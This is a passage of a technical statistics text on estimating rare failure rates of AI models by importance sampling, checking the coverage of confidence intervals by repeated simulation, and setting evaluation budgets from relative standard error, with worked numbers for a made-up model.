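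The proof also holds when the proposal changes during sampling. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas require only that each observation lie in the known range and have mean μ given the earlier observations. An auditor can therefore refit Q after every batch, as long as the defensive share keeps all weights at or below 1/λ. This avoids the problem of combining rounds whose standard errors are unreliable. The same reasoning applies to off-policy evaluation, which reweights decisions made under one policy to estimate how another would perform.

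### Harrison's correction for p-values

Statisticians also use importance sampling to estimate p-values. A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if some null hypothesis is true. When it is small, it is a rare-event probability like μ, and an estimate that is too low can lead to a false discovery. Harrison (2010), in *Conservative Hypothesis Tests and Confidence Intervals using Importance Sampling*, found a simple correction that guarantees the test's error rate.

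Let x be the observed data set, and let P be the distribution of data sets under the null hypothesis. The analyst draws n data sets from Q and adds up the weights of those at least as extreme as x. The usual estimate divides this sum by n. Harrison adds the weight of the observed data set to the sum and divides by n + 1:

p* = (w(x) + sum of the weights of the extreme draws) / (n + 1).

If Q gives too little probability to data like x, then w(x) is large and raises the p-value. When the null hypothesis is true, p* is at most α with probability at most α. This holds for any n, even if the weights have infinite variance, but the analyst must choose Q without looking at x.

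The proof relies on symmetry. Under the null hypothesis x is a draw from P, and weighting it by w(x) lets us treat it as one more draw from Q. Each of the n + 1 data sets is then equally likely to have been the observed one. If we rank them from most to least extreme and add up their weights in that order, the p-value of each data set is the running total at its position, divided by n + 1. The data sets with a p-value of at most α therefore have a combined weight of at most α(n + 1), so the chance of observing one of them is at most α.

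One of Harrison's simulations tests an alternative, putting a normal upper confidence limit on the estimated p-value. It used 10,000 data sets, 10 of which contained a real effect, and adjusted for the number of tests. With 100 importance draws per data set, the uncorrected p-values produced 1,903 false discoveries and the upper limits produced 585. The corrected p-values produced none and found 6 of the 10 real effects. Harrison attributes the failure of the upper limits to standard errors that varied too much.

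The correction also gives confidence intervals for a parameter θ of a statistical model. The analyst tests every possible value of θ and keeps those with a corrected p-value above 5%. The same draws can be used for every test, because only their weights depend on θ. Harrison checked this on a model of how 200 people answer 10 yes-or-no questions, in which θ measures the effect of a known variable on the answers. The proposal was a mixture of 601 distributions designed for values of θ from −6 to 6. Harrison set the true value of θ to 2, generated 1,000 data sets and drew a new importance sample for each. Harrison then computed 95% intervals with and without the correction, using the self-normalised form of the estimate.

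| Importance draws | Coverage, uncorrected | Coverage, corrected | Median length, uncorrected | Median length, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27.1% | 99.3% | 0.36 | 2.10 |
| 50 | 77.9% | 98.0% | 1.00 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 87.9% | 96.9% | 1.10 | 1.38 |

The uncorrected intervals are too short when there are few draws, and the correction lengthens them most where their coverage is worst. At 100 draws, it makes them about a quarter longer and raises coverage above 95%.

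Harrison also reports 82.2% coverage for classical Wald intervals on the same model, with a median length of 1.24. Those intervals rely on a large-sample normal approximation to the distribution of the estimated parameter and do not use importance sampling, so their low coverage is not evidence about weighted estimates.

The guarantee covers the error rate over repeated data sets, not the accuracy of any one p-value. In another of Harrison's examples, 20 million importance draws gave a p-value of 0.068 with a standard error of 0.013. The corrected value was also 0.068, but the true value was about 0.107. Harrison therefore warns against taking agreement between the corrected and uncorrected values as a sign that the estimate has converged.

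An auditor can't apply the correction directly to a failure rate. The correction works because the observed data set is a draw from P under the hypothesis being tested, and there is no such observation to add when estimating μ.

### Samples in which every value is zero

The difference between estimated and guaranteed uncertainty is clearest when the sample contains no variation. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) encountered this case in *Scoring What Matters* when comparing versions of a language model. They used another model to score responses from 1 to 10 and estimated how much an update changed the average score. The updated model often gave exactly the same response as the original, making the score difference zero, so a small sample could contain only zeros.

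One simulation study compared Student intervals (normal intervals with a multiplier from the t distribution), bootstrap intervals, intervals that use only the range of the scores, and empirical Bernstein intervals. It used five artificial settings with known average differences, repeating each 2,000 times with 8, 16, 32 and 64 draws. When all the observed differences were zero, the Student and bootstrap intervals could collapse to a single point at zero. The range-based and empirical Bernstein intervals kept a positive width because their range terms don't depend on the data.

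Zhang and colleagues note that an interval containing only zero is correct if the true difference is zero, so the collapse doesn't mean that these intervals have zero coverage for every pair of models. They also caution that the simulations don't establish any method's coverage for real models. The experiment used no importance weights, so it tests the intervals on all-zero samples without the added problem of a rare, very large weight.

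In their single-prompt example, the two responses' scores differ by at most 9 points, and by zero when the responses match. If all 64 draws match, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the chance of a mismatch is 5.6%, so the average difference is at most 9 × 0.056, or about 0.5 points. Maurer and Pontil's more general bound would allow about 2.9 points. Even the more specific argument needs 663 matching draws to lower the limit to 0.05 points.

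### Learning a set that contains every failure

The inequalities above account for unseen failures by assuming that those failures could have the largest possible weight. In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) instead learn a region of inputs that is certain to contain all the failures, then estimate the probability of that region. This probability can't be lower than the failure rate, so errors in learning the region can only make the answer too high.

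The method was designed for testing self-driving cars in simulation. In the first of its two stages, the analyst runs the simulator on a wide spread of inputs and records which ones cause a failure. The analyst can be certain about the remaining inputs only under an assumption called **orthogonal monotonicity**: if an input causes a failure, so does any input that is at least as extreme in every coordinate. So if an input is safe, every input that is no more extreme in any coordinate is also safe. Each safe test therefore rules out failures in a whole rectangle of inputs.

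The region outside the rectangles is difficult to sample efficiently because its boundary is jagged. Arief and colleagues train a neural network to separate failures from safe inputs, then shrink the set it classifies as safe until that set lies within the rectangles. The region outside this set is larger than the original region but has a simpler shape.

In the second stage, the analyst estimates the probability of the learned region by importance sampling. Unlike the true set of failures, this region has a known formula, so the analyst can search it systematically for its dominant points, which are the most likely inputs in each of its parts, and build a proposal that covers them all. This removes the risk of overlooking part of the learned region.

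Arief and colleagues tested the method on a two-dimensional problem with failure rates of 4 × 10⁻²⁴ and below. The learned upper and lower bounds contained the reference value in every case. The cross-entropy method converged to one of two dominant points and underestimated the rate by 50%, although its reported relative error was below 1% in some cases. Using the rectangles directly gave an upper bound about 100 times higher than the neural network's.

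Another experiment, with 15 input dimensions, simulated a car following a lead car whose driver accelerates and brakes at random. In one setting, the neural network's region had 42 dominant points, compared with 5,644 for the rectangles. The experiment shows that the method is practical in 15 dimensions, but it can't confirm the method's bounds because the true crash rate was unknown.

The method has what Arief and colleagues call a relaxed efficiency certificate. For any chosen ε and δ, the chance that the estimate falls below μ by more than a fraction ε is at most δ, and the number of draws needed grows no faster than a power of log(1/μ) as failures become rarer. This growth rate doesn't determine how many draws are enough in a particular problem, so the certificate doesn't by itself provide a 95% limit for a sample of 10,000.

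The guarantee also depends on the structure of the problem. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, set out the conditions for a broader class of input distributions. The analyst must know the input distribution and be able to change it, its tails must be light, and the failure set must be monotone. Under these conditions, a poor classifier makes the bound higher than necessary but still valid. If the failure set isn't monotone, a rectangle classed as safe because of a safe test can contain failures, and the bound can be too low.

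Monotonicity is plausible for braking, since a car that avoids a crash when the driver ahead brakes hard should also avoid one when that driver brakes gently. Prompts have no comparable ordering, and changing one name in a mathematics problem can turn a right answer into a wrong one. In the made-up model, failures outside A follow no pattern that would let us infer from one safe input that others are safe. A region certain to contain all these failures would have to include nearly every input, so the upper bound would be close to 1.

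## Checking coverage by repeating the measurement

Few of the intervals described so far have proven coverage and are also narrow enough to be useful. For the rest, the auditor has to measure coverage by repeating the whole measurement many times on a test case with a known failure rate and counting how often the interval contains that rate.

### The procedure

1. Choose a test case with a known failure rate μ, or with a reference value accurate enough to stand in for it.
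2. Fix in advance the number of draws n, the proposal (or the rule for fitting it), the interval method, the nominal level and the number of repetitions m.
3. Draw a sample set of n cases and compute the estimate and the interval.
4. Record the width of the interval and whether it contains the reference value. If it misses, record whether it lies below or above.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with fresh random draws until there are m sample sets.
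6. Divide the number of intervals that contain the reference value by m. This is the measured coverage.

For the made-up model, 1,000 sample sets of 10,000 draws would give about 95 normal intervals that contain the true rate and about 905 that miss it. Nearly all of the misses would be too low. A 95% interval should miss about 2.5% of the time on each side. If all the misses are underestimates, the upper limit falls below the true rate twice as often as it should, even when total coverage is exactly 95%.

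The mean width alone can be misleading. In the made-up model, nine intervals in ten have a width of 0.00002 and most of the others have a width of 0.004. The mean width is about 0.0004, which looks reasonable next to a failure rate of 0.0006, but no interval has a width close to that mean.

A mistake in the code can make a good interval appear to have poor coverage. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* recommends including a method with known properties. For this check, the auditor can add plain sampling with the Clopper–Pearson interval. If that interval's measured coverage is clearly below 95%, the code has a mistake.

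The repetitions must also be independent. Computers produce random numbers in a fixed sequence, so if each repetition starts one step further along than the previous one, it reuses almost all the same numbers. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* advises setting the starting point once for the whole study and, in parallel runs, giving each processor a separate stream of numbers. It also warns that some software resets the starting point internally. A bootstrap routine that does this would use the same resampling pattern in every repetition.

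### What 100 or 1,000 repetitions can show

Measured coverage is an estimate with standard error √(c(1 − c)/m), where c is the true coverage and m is the number of sample sets. For c = 99%, the standard error is 1 percentage point with 100 sample sets and 0.3 points with 1,000. *Comparing variable and feature selection strategies for prediction*, a protocol for a medical simulation study, uses this formula to justify 1,500 repetitions, which give a standard error of about 0.6 points at 95% coverage.

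Suppose an auditor accepts a 99% interval if it contains the reference value in at least 98 of 100 sample sets. The binomial distribution gives the chance of acceptance for any true coverage. The last column applies the same 98% threshold to 1,000 sample sets.

| True coverage | Accepted with 100 sets | Accepted with 1,000 sets |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 99.8% |
| 98% | 68% | 56% |
| 97% | 42% | 3% |
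| 95% | 12% | practically never |
| 90% | 0.2% | practically never |

A hundred sample sets, the number Kim and colleagues used, are enough to detect coverage as low as the 9.5% in the made-up model. They can't reliably distinguish 99% coverage from 97%, although an interval with 97% coverage misses the true failure rate three times as often.

If 98 of 100 intervals contain the reference value, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the true coverage is about 93% to 99.8%. The normal approximation gives 95.3% to 100.7%, so its lower limit is too optimistic and its upper limit exceeds the possible maximum. If all 100 contain it, Clopper–Pearson gives 96.4% to 100%. *A Survey of Confidence Interval Formulae for Coverage Analysis* (Lee, McNickle and Pawlikowski, 1998) notes that analysts commonly used the normal approximation because it was easier, and that computers have removed that advantage.

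Too few repetitions can also make a sound method look faulty. In an example from *How to check a simulation study*, an unbiased method appeared to have a bias of −0.094 after 100 repetitions. The standard error was 0.049, so the result was compatible with no bias. The article suggests about 1,000 repetitions to detect a bias of that size.

Guidance on simulation studies therefore recommends publishing the Monte Carlo error, the uncertainty due to the limited number of repetitions. *Clinical Trial Simulation* recommends this for simulated drug trials, and *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* lists omitting it as a common pitfall. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* reviewed 100 studies and found that 53% of those for which coverage was relevant reported it, but only 14% reported the length of the intervals.

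### Coverage at every nominal level

An auditor can get more from the same repetitions by checking all nominal levels at once. Schruben proposed the method in 1980, in *A Coverage Function for Interval Estimators of Simulation Response*. For each sample set, the auditor finds the lowest nominal level at which the interval would contain the true rate. For the normal interval, this level is

η* = 2Φ(|μ̂ − μ|/SE) − 1,

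where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. An estimate that is 1.96 standard errors from the truth has η* = 0.95. If the interval method is correct, η* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The coverage function is the share of sample sets with η* at or below each level, so a correct method gives a straight diagonal line when the auditor plots it against the nominal level.

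In a typical run of the made-up model, the estimate is 18 standard errors too low, so η* is almost 1. In a run with one failure outside region A, η* is about 0.63. The coverage function therefore stays near zero up to a nominal level of about 63%. It then rises to 9% and remains below 10% until the nominal level is almost 100%, so no choice of multiplier would fix this interval.

*New Measures of Robustness in Rare Event Simulation* (Cancela, Rubino and Tuffin, 2005) applied the coverage function to a small network in which a direct link and a two-link detour connect two points. Each link breaks with probability ε, and the network fails when no route is left. Their method has the same variance as plain sampling but takes less computing time. For each ε, they generated 500 sample sets of 10,000 draws each. With ε at 0.5, 0.1 or 0.05, the largest gap between the coverage function and the diagonal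 was 0.05 to 0.06, which chance alone could produce with 500 sets. At ε = 0.01, the largest gap was 0.25.

The failure rate at ε = 0.01 is 0.000199, so a sample set contains about two failures on average. About 14% of sample sets contain none and give a zero-width interval at zero, so a 95% interval has coverage of about 86%. The largest gap, 0.25, occurs at nominal levels near zero. About 27% of sample sets contain exactly two failures, and their estimate is so close to the true rate that even a very narrow interval contains it. An auditor should therefore look at the curve near the levels that matter, usually 95% or 99%, instead of relying on its largest gap.

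When Cancela and colleagues fixed the computing time at ten seconds instead of fixing the number of draws, the curve stayed close to the diagonal for every ε. Their method works faster as failures become rarer, so each sample set still contained many failures.

An interval can have good coverage at one level and still not be useful. Schmeiser and Yeh (2002), in *On Choosing a Single Criterion for Confidence-Interval Procedures*, describe a rule that ignores most of the data. It reports an interval from minus infinity to infinity with probability 95%, and a single point at the estimate otherwise. Its coverage is exactly 95%. The problem is visible in the coverage function, which is flat at 95% instead of rising along the diagonal.

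They propose judging each interval against the one that an expert would compute from the same data with extra information, such as the true variance. In the made-up model, the true standard deviation of the estimate is 0.000316, so the expert's interval for a typical run is −0.0001 to 0.0011, which contains the true rate. For a run with one failure outside A, it is 0.0009 to 0.0021, which does not contain the true rate. The expert's interval therefore contains the true rate in the nine runs out of ten where the ordinary interval misses it, but misses it in nearly all the others.

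### Reporting only the settings that pass

An auditor may test an interval on several failure types, sample sizes or values of λ and then recommend the settings that did well. Suppose ten settings all have a true coverage of 95%, and the auditor accepts a 99% interval if it covers the true value in at least 98 of 100 repetitions. Each setting has a 12% chance of passing, so there is a 72% chance that at least one does. The settings that pass have an average measured coverage of 98.4%. Reporting only those settings would overstate coverage by more than three percentage points on average, even if every count were correct.

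The opposite mistake, rejecting a good setting, is also likely. If all ten settings have 99% coverage, there is a 56% chance that at least one fails the test. An auditor who drops the settings that fail and keeps the rest has learned nothing about which settings are safe.

*Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) points out that researchers have more room for such choices in simulations than in other studies, because they can rerun a simulation under different conditions with almost no effort. Adjusting a design is often legitimate, but the paper calls it questionable when it serves to confirm the researcher's hopes about a method. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) adds that simulation studies produce so many results that selective reporting can easily favour one method.

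The auditor can avoid this bias by choosing settings with one group of sample sets and then measuring the coverage of those settings again with new sample sets. The published results should still include every setting tested, because someone planning a new audit can't know whether it will resemble the settings that passed or those that failed.

### Holding the proposal fixed or refitting it

When the proposal is fitted to data, the auditor has to decide whether to refit it for each repetition. Drawing every sample set from the same fitted proposal checks coverage for that proposal only, while refitting it each time checks coverage for the whole procedure, including the chance that the fit goes badly.

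Tuffin and Ridder (2012), in *Probabilistic Bounded Relative Error for Rare Event Simulation Learning Techniques*, show how much the fitted proposal can vary between runs. In their example, a failure occurs when an exponential variable with mean 1 falls below 0.01, which has a probability of 0.00995. The proposal is also exponential, and the cross-entropy method chooses its rate from 1,000 plain draws, of which about ten fail. The best rate is about 160. They repeated the fit 100 times, each time followed by a million draws for the estimate. The best proposal had a rate of 158 and a variance of 0.000053 per draw, while the worst had a rate of 492 and a variance of 0.00045. The paper gives the ratio of the variances as 12, but its printed figures give 8.5. By those figures, the worst proposal needs 8.5 times as many draws as the best for the same precision, though its variance is still about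 22 times smaller than that of plain sampling.

Because of this, Tuffin and Ridder argue that a claim about the relative error of a fitted method should include a probability. Their weaker definition requires that, for any chosen probability below 1, the relative error stays below some fixed limit with at least that probability, however rare the failure becomes. They separate the randomness in the fit from the randomness in the draws that follow it.

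Their experiment compared variances and didn't measure coverage. A larger variance doesn't necessarily lower coverage, because the standard error should grow with it. Coverage falls when some fitted proposals miss a failure region. Suppose that 80% of fits find every important region and give 95% coverage, while the other 20% miss one and give 40% coverage. The whole procedure then has 84% coverage, but an auditor who fits the proposal once and reuses it for every repetition will measure about 95% or about 40%.

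Drawing more sample sets from each fit doesn't make up for having few fits. With 1,000 fits and one sample set from each, the standard error of the measured coverage is 1.2 percentage points. With ten fits and 100 sample sets from each, it is about 7 points, because the result depends mainly on how many of the ten fits were bad. The sample sets are clustered by fit, just as outputs are clustered by prompt when an auditor generates several from each prompt.

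The right test depends on the claim. Someone who publishes one fitted proposal and reuses it on the same system needs to know the coverage of that proposal. Someone who recommends the fitting method for other models needs to refit the proposal in each repetition, and also repeat every other step that depends on random results, such as choosing λ after a pilot sample or stopping once the RSE looks small enough.

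### Reusing the fitting draws

The simplest safe choice is to leave the draws used to fit the proposal out of the estimate. The proposal is then fixed before the first draw used in the estimate, and the draws in the estimate are independent given that proposal. Auditors may still want to include the fitting draws because they use up part of the budget.

If the auditor does include them, each draw needs a weight based on the proposal that produced it. A draw from round k has the weight

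w(x) = P(x)/Qₖ(x),

where Qₖ is the proposal used in that round. The estimate is unbiased as long as the auditor settles Qₖ before drawing from it and fixes the number of draws in advance. Suppose that an auditor of the made-up model first takes 1,000 plain draws and then 10,000 from the usual proposal. The plain draws have a weight of 1. Giving them the weights of the later proposal, 1/900.1 inside A and 10 outside, would make their average 0.001 instead of 0.0006.

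Another option is to treat all 11,000 draws as one sample from a mixture:

w(x) = 11,000 × P(x) / (1,000 × P(x) + 10,000 × Q(x)).

A draw outside A then has weight 5.5, whichever round produced it, and the true standard deviation of the estimate falls from 0.000316 to 0.000224. This calculation holds only if the auditor knew about region A beforehand. If the auditor used the first 1,000 draws to choose Q, the estimate can be too low.

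To see why, suppose failures are scattered over a huge number of inputs that are each unlikely, and the fit puts all of Q on the few that failed in the first round. The formula gives those failures almost no weight because Q makes them so common, and the second round only produces the same inputs again. The estimate is close to the combined probability of the failures already seen, which may be a tiny part of μ. The formula shows no sign of the problem, because the plain draws keep every weight at or below 11.

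Harrison allows each draw to come from its own randomly chosen proposal, with a weight based on that proposal, and notes that this adds randomness to the result. His proof requires the proposals to be chosen independently from one distribution, so it doesn't cover a proposal that the auditor refits to earlier draws.

Refitting also affects the standard error. Tuffin and Ridder describe the data from a continually updated proposal as correlated, which complicates the analysis. But if each draw is weighted using the proposal that produced it, the errors of different draws are uncorrelated, though still dependent, because the early draws determine how variable the later ones are. The betting intervals account for this dependence and the normal interval may not, so a coverage check has to include the refitting.

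The length of the fitting stage can also cause bias. An auditor might take plain draws until the first failure and estimate μ as one divided by the number of draws. For the made-up model, this estimate averages about 7.4 times the true rate, because an occasional early failure makes the estimate very large.

### Where the reference value comes from

Enumeration works when the target distribution has few enough cases to run the model on all of them. An auditor with 100,000 versions of a mathematics problem can run the model once on each and store the results in a table. The weighted share of failures in this table is an exact reference value for the table. The auditor can then draw thousands of sample sets and look up their results without running the model again.

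Without a table, 1,000 sample sets of 10,000 draws would take ten million model runs. The same number of plain draws would measure the made-up model's failure rate directly, with an RSE of 1.3%. If the auditor reruns a model that answers randomly, the table is no longer exact. With 60 failures in 100,000 equally likely versions, the reference failure rate could have an RSE of up to 13%.

**A very large plain sample** gives an unbiased reference even if the proposal misses some failures, but its error affects every comparison. If the reference is off by half the standard error of the intervals, a correct 95% interval will have a measured coverage of about 92%. Adding more sample sets doesn't correct this, because they are all compared with the same reference. In the made-up model, for intervals with an RSE of 10%, a reference with an RSE of 2.5% needs about 1,600 failures, or 2.7 million plain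 draws.

The auditor can check coverage with planted failures, whose true rate can be calculated. The auditor replaces the usual judge of failure with a rule, such as one that counts a case as a failure if it contains a certain name and a certain number. The probability of that combination under P is the reference value, and the check doesn't need the model. To imitate diffuse failures, the auditor can also mark one input in 10,000 as a failure, using a fixed scrambling rule unrelated to the input's content.

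The result depends on where the failures are. If an auditor of the made-up model plants failures only in region A, the true rate is 0.0005 and the normal interval contains it about 95% of the time, but the auditor learns nothing about failures elsewhere. For the test to be useful, some of the planted failures must be unknown to whoever built the proposal.

**A longer run of the same proposal** gives a reference value with little computation, but it can hide the error. If the auditor takes 100,000 draws from the made-up model's proposal, there is a 37% chance that none is a failure outside A. The reference value is then about 0.0005, with an apparent RSE of 0.35%. Ordinary sample sets of 10,000 draws usually give intervals around 0.0005 as well, so the measured coverage is about 94%, although the true coverage is 9.5%.

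Pooling many sample sets is safer. A hundred sets of 10,000 draws contain about ten failures outside A, so about ten of the estimates will be near 0.0015 and the rest near 0.0005. Their average is close to 0.0006, which most of the individual intervals exclude. Pooling still fails if the proposal has no defensive share.

### Checks when the true rate is unknown

A real audit usually has no reference value, since importance sampling would be unnecessary if it did. Auditors can instead test the method on a more common version of the failure, whose rate plain sampling can measure. Rubino and Tuffin (2009), in *Monte Carlo & Rare Events*, give an example where this would mislead. A system with four repairable components breaks down with a probability of about 2ε², and two sequences of component failures each contribute about ε². Rubino and Tuffin drew 10,000 samples for each value of ε, using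 the same random numbers throughout.

| ε | Approximate true rate | Estimate | Confidence interval | Margin relative to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.03 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.81 to 2.25 × 10⁻⁴ | 11% |
| 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.37 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.56 to 3.19 × 10⁻⁶ | 34% |
| 0.0002 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.48 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.58 to 11.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 76% |
| 0.0001 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.995 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.980 to 1.010 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5% |

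The first three intervals contain the true rate. The fourth is by far the most precise, but its estimate is half the true rate, as are the estimates for smaller ε. One of the two sequences includes a step whose probability is still of order ε under the proposal. At ε = 0.0001, 10,000 draws are about as likely to miss that sequence as to include it.

An auditor who checked only the first row would have approved the method. The margins are a better warning sign than the coverage. They grow from 11% to 76% as failures become rarer, then suddenly fall to 1.5%, which should raise suspicion. The made-up model could mislead an auditor in the same way. If cases outside A failed once in 100 instead of once in 10,000, a sample set would contain about ten failures outside A, and the normal interval's coverage would be about 93%.

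If independent estimates from two **different proposals** differ by far more than expected from their standard errors, at least one interval is unreliable. Agreement is weaker evidence that the intervals are reliable, because auditors often build both proposals from the same known failures. For example, two proposals for the made-up model that both concentrate on A, with defensive shares of 10% and 20%, would each give an estimate near 0.0005 in 74% of cases. The second proposal should therefore come from a separate search for failures, ideally by people who haven't seen the first.

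Another substitute estimates coverage from the audit's own data. The auditor fits a distribution to the data, simulates new samples from it, and counts how often the interval contains the fitted distribution's mean. Loh's *Calibrating Confidence Coefficients* recommends reporting this estimated coverage beside the nominal level and proves that the method works in large samples for several common problems. But if the auditor simply resamples a typical run of the made-up model, every failure has a weight of 0.00111 and the mean is 0.0005, so the estimated coverage would be about 95%.

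A plain-sampling cross-check doesn't depend on the proposal, but it needs many draws to detect a moderate error. For example, 10,000 plain draws contain five failures on average if the true rate is 0.0005, and six if it is 0.0006. The best rule for telling the two rates apart is to choose the higher one when there are six or more failures. Six or more failures occur 55% of the time at 0.0006 and 38% of the time at 0.0005, so the rule is right only 59% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Distinguishing the two rates with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level would take about 400,000 plain draws.

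The cross-check can still rule out large errors. With six failures, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit is 0.0013. If the true rate were 0.005, there would be about 50 failures, and an auditor who had reported 0.0005 would notice the discrepancy.

The auditor can learn more from the same draws by checking where the failures are. In the made-up model, 10,000 plain draws have a 63% chance of including at least one failure outside A. That chance would be under 10% if failures there contributed only 0.00001 to μ, which is about the margin of the interval from a typical run. So a single failure outside A is a good reason to doubt the reported interval, even when the total count agrees with it.

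## Using relative standard error to set the evaluation budget

An auditor who has chosen a proposal and an interval method still has to decide how many cases to draw. If σ is the standard deviation of the weighted failure X, the mean of n draws has a standard error of σ/√n. Dividing this by μ gives the RSE, and solving for n gives

n = (σ/μ)² / RSE².

The proposal determines σ/μ and the auditor chooses the RSE. Halving the RSE takes four times as many draws.

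Under plain sampling σ² equals μ(1 − μ), so for a rare failure

n ≈ 1/(μ × RSE²).

The expected number of failures, nμ, is then 1/RSE². An RSE of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, however rare they are. For the made-up model, this means 167,000 plain draws, while an RSE of 1% would take 16.7 million.

### Choosing a target

The half-width of a normal interval, as a share of the estimate, is 1.96 times the RSE at the 95% level and 2.58 times at the 99% level.

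| RSE | 95% half-width | 99% half-width | Failures needed under plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 129% | 4 |
| 25% | 49% | 64% | 16 |
| 10% | 20% | 26% | 100 |
| 5% | 10% | 13% | 400 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 10,000 |

When the RSE is large, the log-scale interval is a better guide. At an RSE of 25%, the 95% log-scale interval runs from 39% below the estimate to 63% above it.

Physicists who simulate radiation have used targets of this kind for decades. MCNP, a program that simulates particles moving through matter, prints the RSE beside every result. Its manual, from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2003), classes results with an RSE above 50% as "garbage". Results between 20% and 50% may be wrong by a factor of a few, those between 10% and 20% are questionable, and those below 10% are generally reliable. The limit is 5% for point detectors, which estimate radiation at a single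 point and occasionally record a very large contribution from a particle that collides nearby. The laboratory based these thresholds on experience with many problems, and they apply only when the simulation has sampled every important region well. Shultis and Bahadori (2024), in *An MCNP Primer*, keep the 10% and 5% limits but warn beginners that the RSE alone can't show whether a result is acceptable.

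The RSE has to refer to the failure rate, not the success rate. The made-up model succeeds 99.94% of the time, and by the same formula, six plain draws would measure that success rate with an RSE of 1%.

### The ceiling on savings

The table applies the formula to the made-up model for an RSE of 10%. The last row uses a split between region A and the rest that is close to the best possible.

| Sampling | (σ/μ)² | Draws needed | Saving over plain sampling | Failures among the draws |
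|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,666 | 167,000 | – | 100 |
| λ = 0.1 | 2,777 | 278,000 | none (1.7 times the cost) | 125,000 |
| λ = 0.5 | 557 | 56,000 | 3.0 times | 14,000 |
| λ = 0.93 | 317 | 32,000 | 5.3 times | 1,100 |

No choice of λ can save much more than a factor of six. The variance of X is approximately

Σ P(x)² · r(x)/Q(x),

where r(x) is the chance of failure on case x. The proposal knows nothing about the cases outside A, so it has to sample them in proportion to P. Even if it sent every draw there, Q(x) would be only 0.1% higher than P(x), and the diffuse failures would still contribute about 0.0001 to the variance. Under plain sampling the total variance is about 0.0006, six times as much.

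If a share d of all failures lies outside the regions the proposal targets, and those regions have little probability under P, the saving can't exceed a factor of about 1/d. For example, if diffuse failures make up 1% of the total, they limit the saving to a factor of about 100. This limit doesn't depend on the target RSE, and the auditor can raise it only by finding where more of the failures lie.

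If all failures were in A, the same proposal with λ = 0.1 would have a (σ/μ)² of 1.22 and would reach a 10% RSE in about 120 draws, compared with 200,000 plain draws. The diffuse failures, which make up a sixth of the total, raise the number of draws needed to 278,000.

### Planning from a pilot sample

The auditor doesn't know σ or μ in advance. The usual procedure is to estimate them from a small pilot sample:

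1. Draw a pilot sample from the proposal and compute its mean μ̂ and standard deviation s.
2. Set n = (s/μ̂)²/RSE².
3. Draw n new cases and compute the estimate and interval from those cases alone.

The auditor should leave the pilot out of the final estimate because the pilot determined n. A pilot that happens to show little variation leads to a small n, so it would make up a large share of the combined sample.

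Under plain sampling, the procedure works fairly well once the pilot contains several failures. A pilot of 10,000 draws from the made-up model has six failures on average, which would lead the auditor to plan 167,000 draws. With three failures the auditor would plan 333,000, and with nine, 111,000. Across that range, the final RSE will be between 7% and 12%.

With the λ = 0.1 proposal, the planned number of draws is usually too small by a factor of more than 2,000. A pilot of 1,000 draws has a 99% chance of containing no failure outside A. In that case, about 450 draws fail, all with the same weight, so (s/μ̂)² is about 1.22 and the auditor plans 120 draws. The true RSE with 120 draws is about 480%, but the RSE estimated from the final sample will almost certainly be about 10%.

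The occasional pilot that contains a diffuse failure also leads to the wrong budget. The failure raises the estimated mean to 0.0105, and the auditor plans about 91,000 draws, a third of the number needed.

The MCNP manual describes a real calculation that went wrong in the same way. It used a deliberately inefficient point detector to measure neutrons leaking through a concrete shell. After 14,000 simulated particles, the RSE was 4.1% and had been falling at the expected rate, but the estimate was a quarter of the correct value. At the efficiency measured up to that point, reaching an RSE of 3.5% would have taken about a minute of computing. The simulation reached 3.5% only after 200 million particles, which by the manual's figures took more than nine days.

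MCNP runs ten statistical checks to catch such cases, and some of them gave a warning here. One requires the relative variance of the estimated variance to be below 0.1. Another is a version of the Pareto tail check. A typical run of 10,000 draws from the made-up model would pass both. The estimate for the first check would be about 0.000004, while the true value is about 10. The run would pass the tail check because its largest values are all identical, and MCNP gives a perfect score if the 100 largest values differ by less than 1%, on the assumption that they have reached an upper limit.

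Short test runs can also lead an auditor to choose the wrong proposal. The manual suggests trying several settings briefly and keeping the most efficient, although it warns that chance can obscure the comparison. In typical test runs of the made-up model, λ = 0.1 appears to need only 40% as many draws as λ = 0.5, when it actually needs five times as many.

### Allowing for failures the pilot missed

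One remedy is to set a minimum number of draws outside the known regions before looking at any results. Suppose the auditor wants to be 95% sure of seeing at least one diffuse failure if such failures add 0.0001 or more to μ. By the rule of three, this requires 3/0.0001 = 30,000 draws outside A. The total is then about 32,000 draws with λ = 0.93, but 300,000 with λ = 0.1.

The auditor can also plan for the least favourable amount of diffuse failure. Let a be the contribution of the known regions to μ, which a pilot measures well, and let b be the unknown contribution of everything else. When λ is small enough for the diffuse failures to dominate the variance, σ² is about b/λ, so

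n ≈ b / (λ × (a + b)² × RSE²).

If b is tiny, the diffuse failures hardly matter. If b is very large, they are common enough to measure easily. The worst case is b = a, when half of all failures are diffuse, and then

n ≈ 1/(4λ × a × RSE²).

With a = 0.0005 and an RSE of 10%, this gives 500,000 draws for λ = 0.1 and 100,000 for λ = 0.5. Both are about 1.8 times what the made-up model needs, a modest increase for a plan that doesn't rely on the pilot having found a diffuse failure. The formula also makes it obvious that a smaller λ requires more draws.

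For users who need a cautious answer, MCNP prints the mean and RSE recomputed as if the largest score so far had occurred again on the next particle. In the made-up model, repeating the largest observed weight would change almost nothing, so an auditor can instead add one imaginary failure with the largest possible weight, 1/λ. For a pilot of 10,000 draws with λ = 0.1, this raises the planned sample size from 120 to about 440,000.

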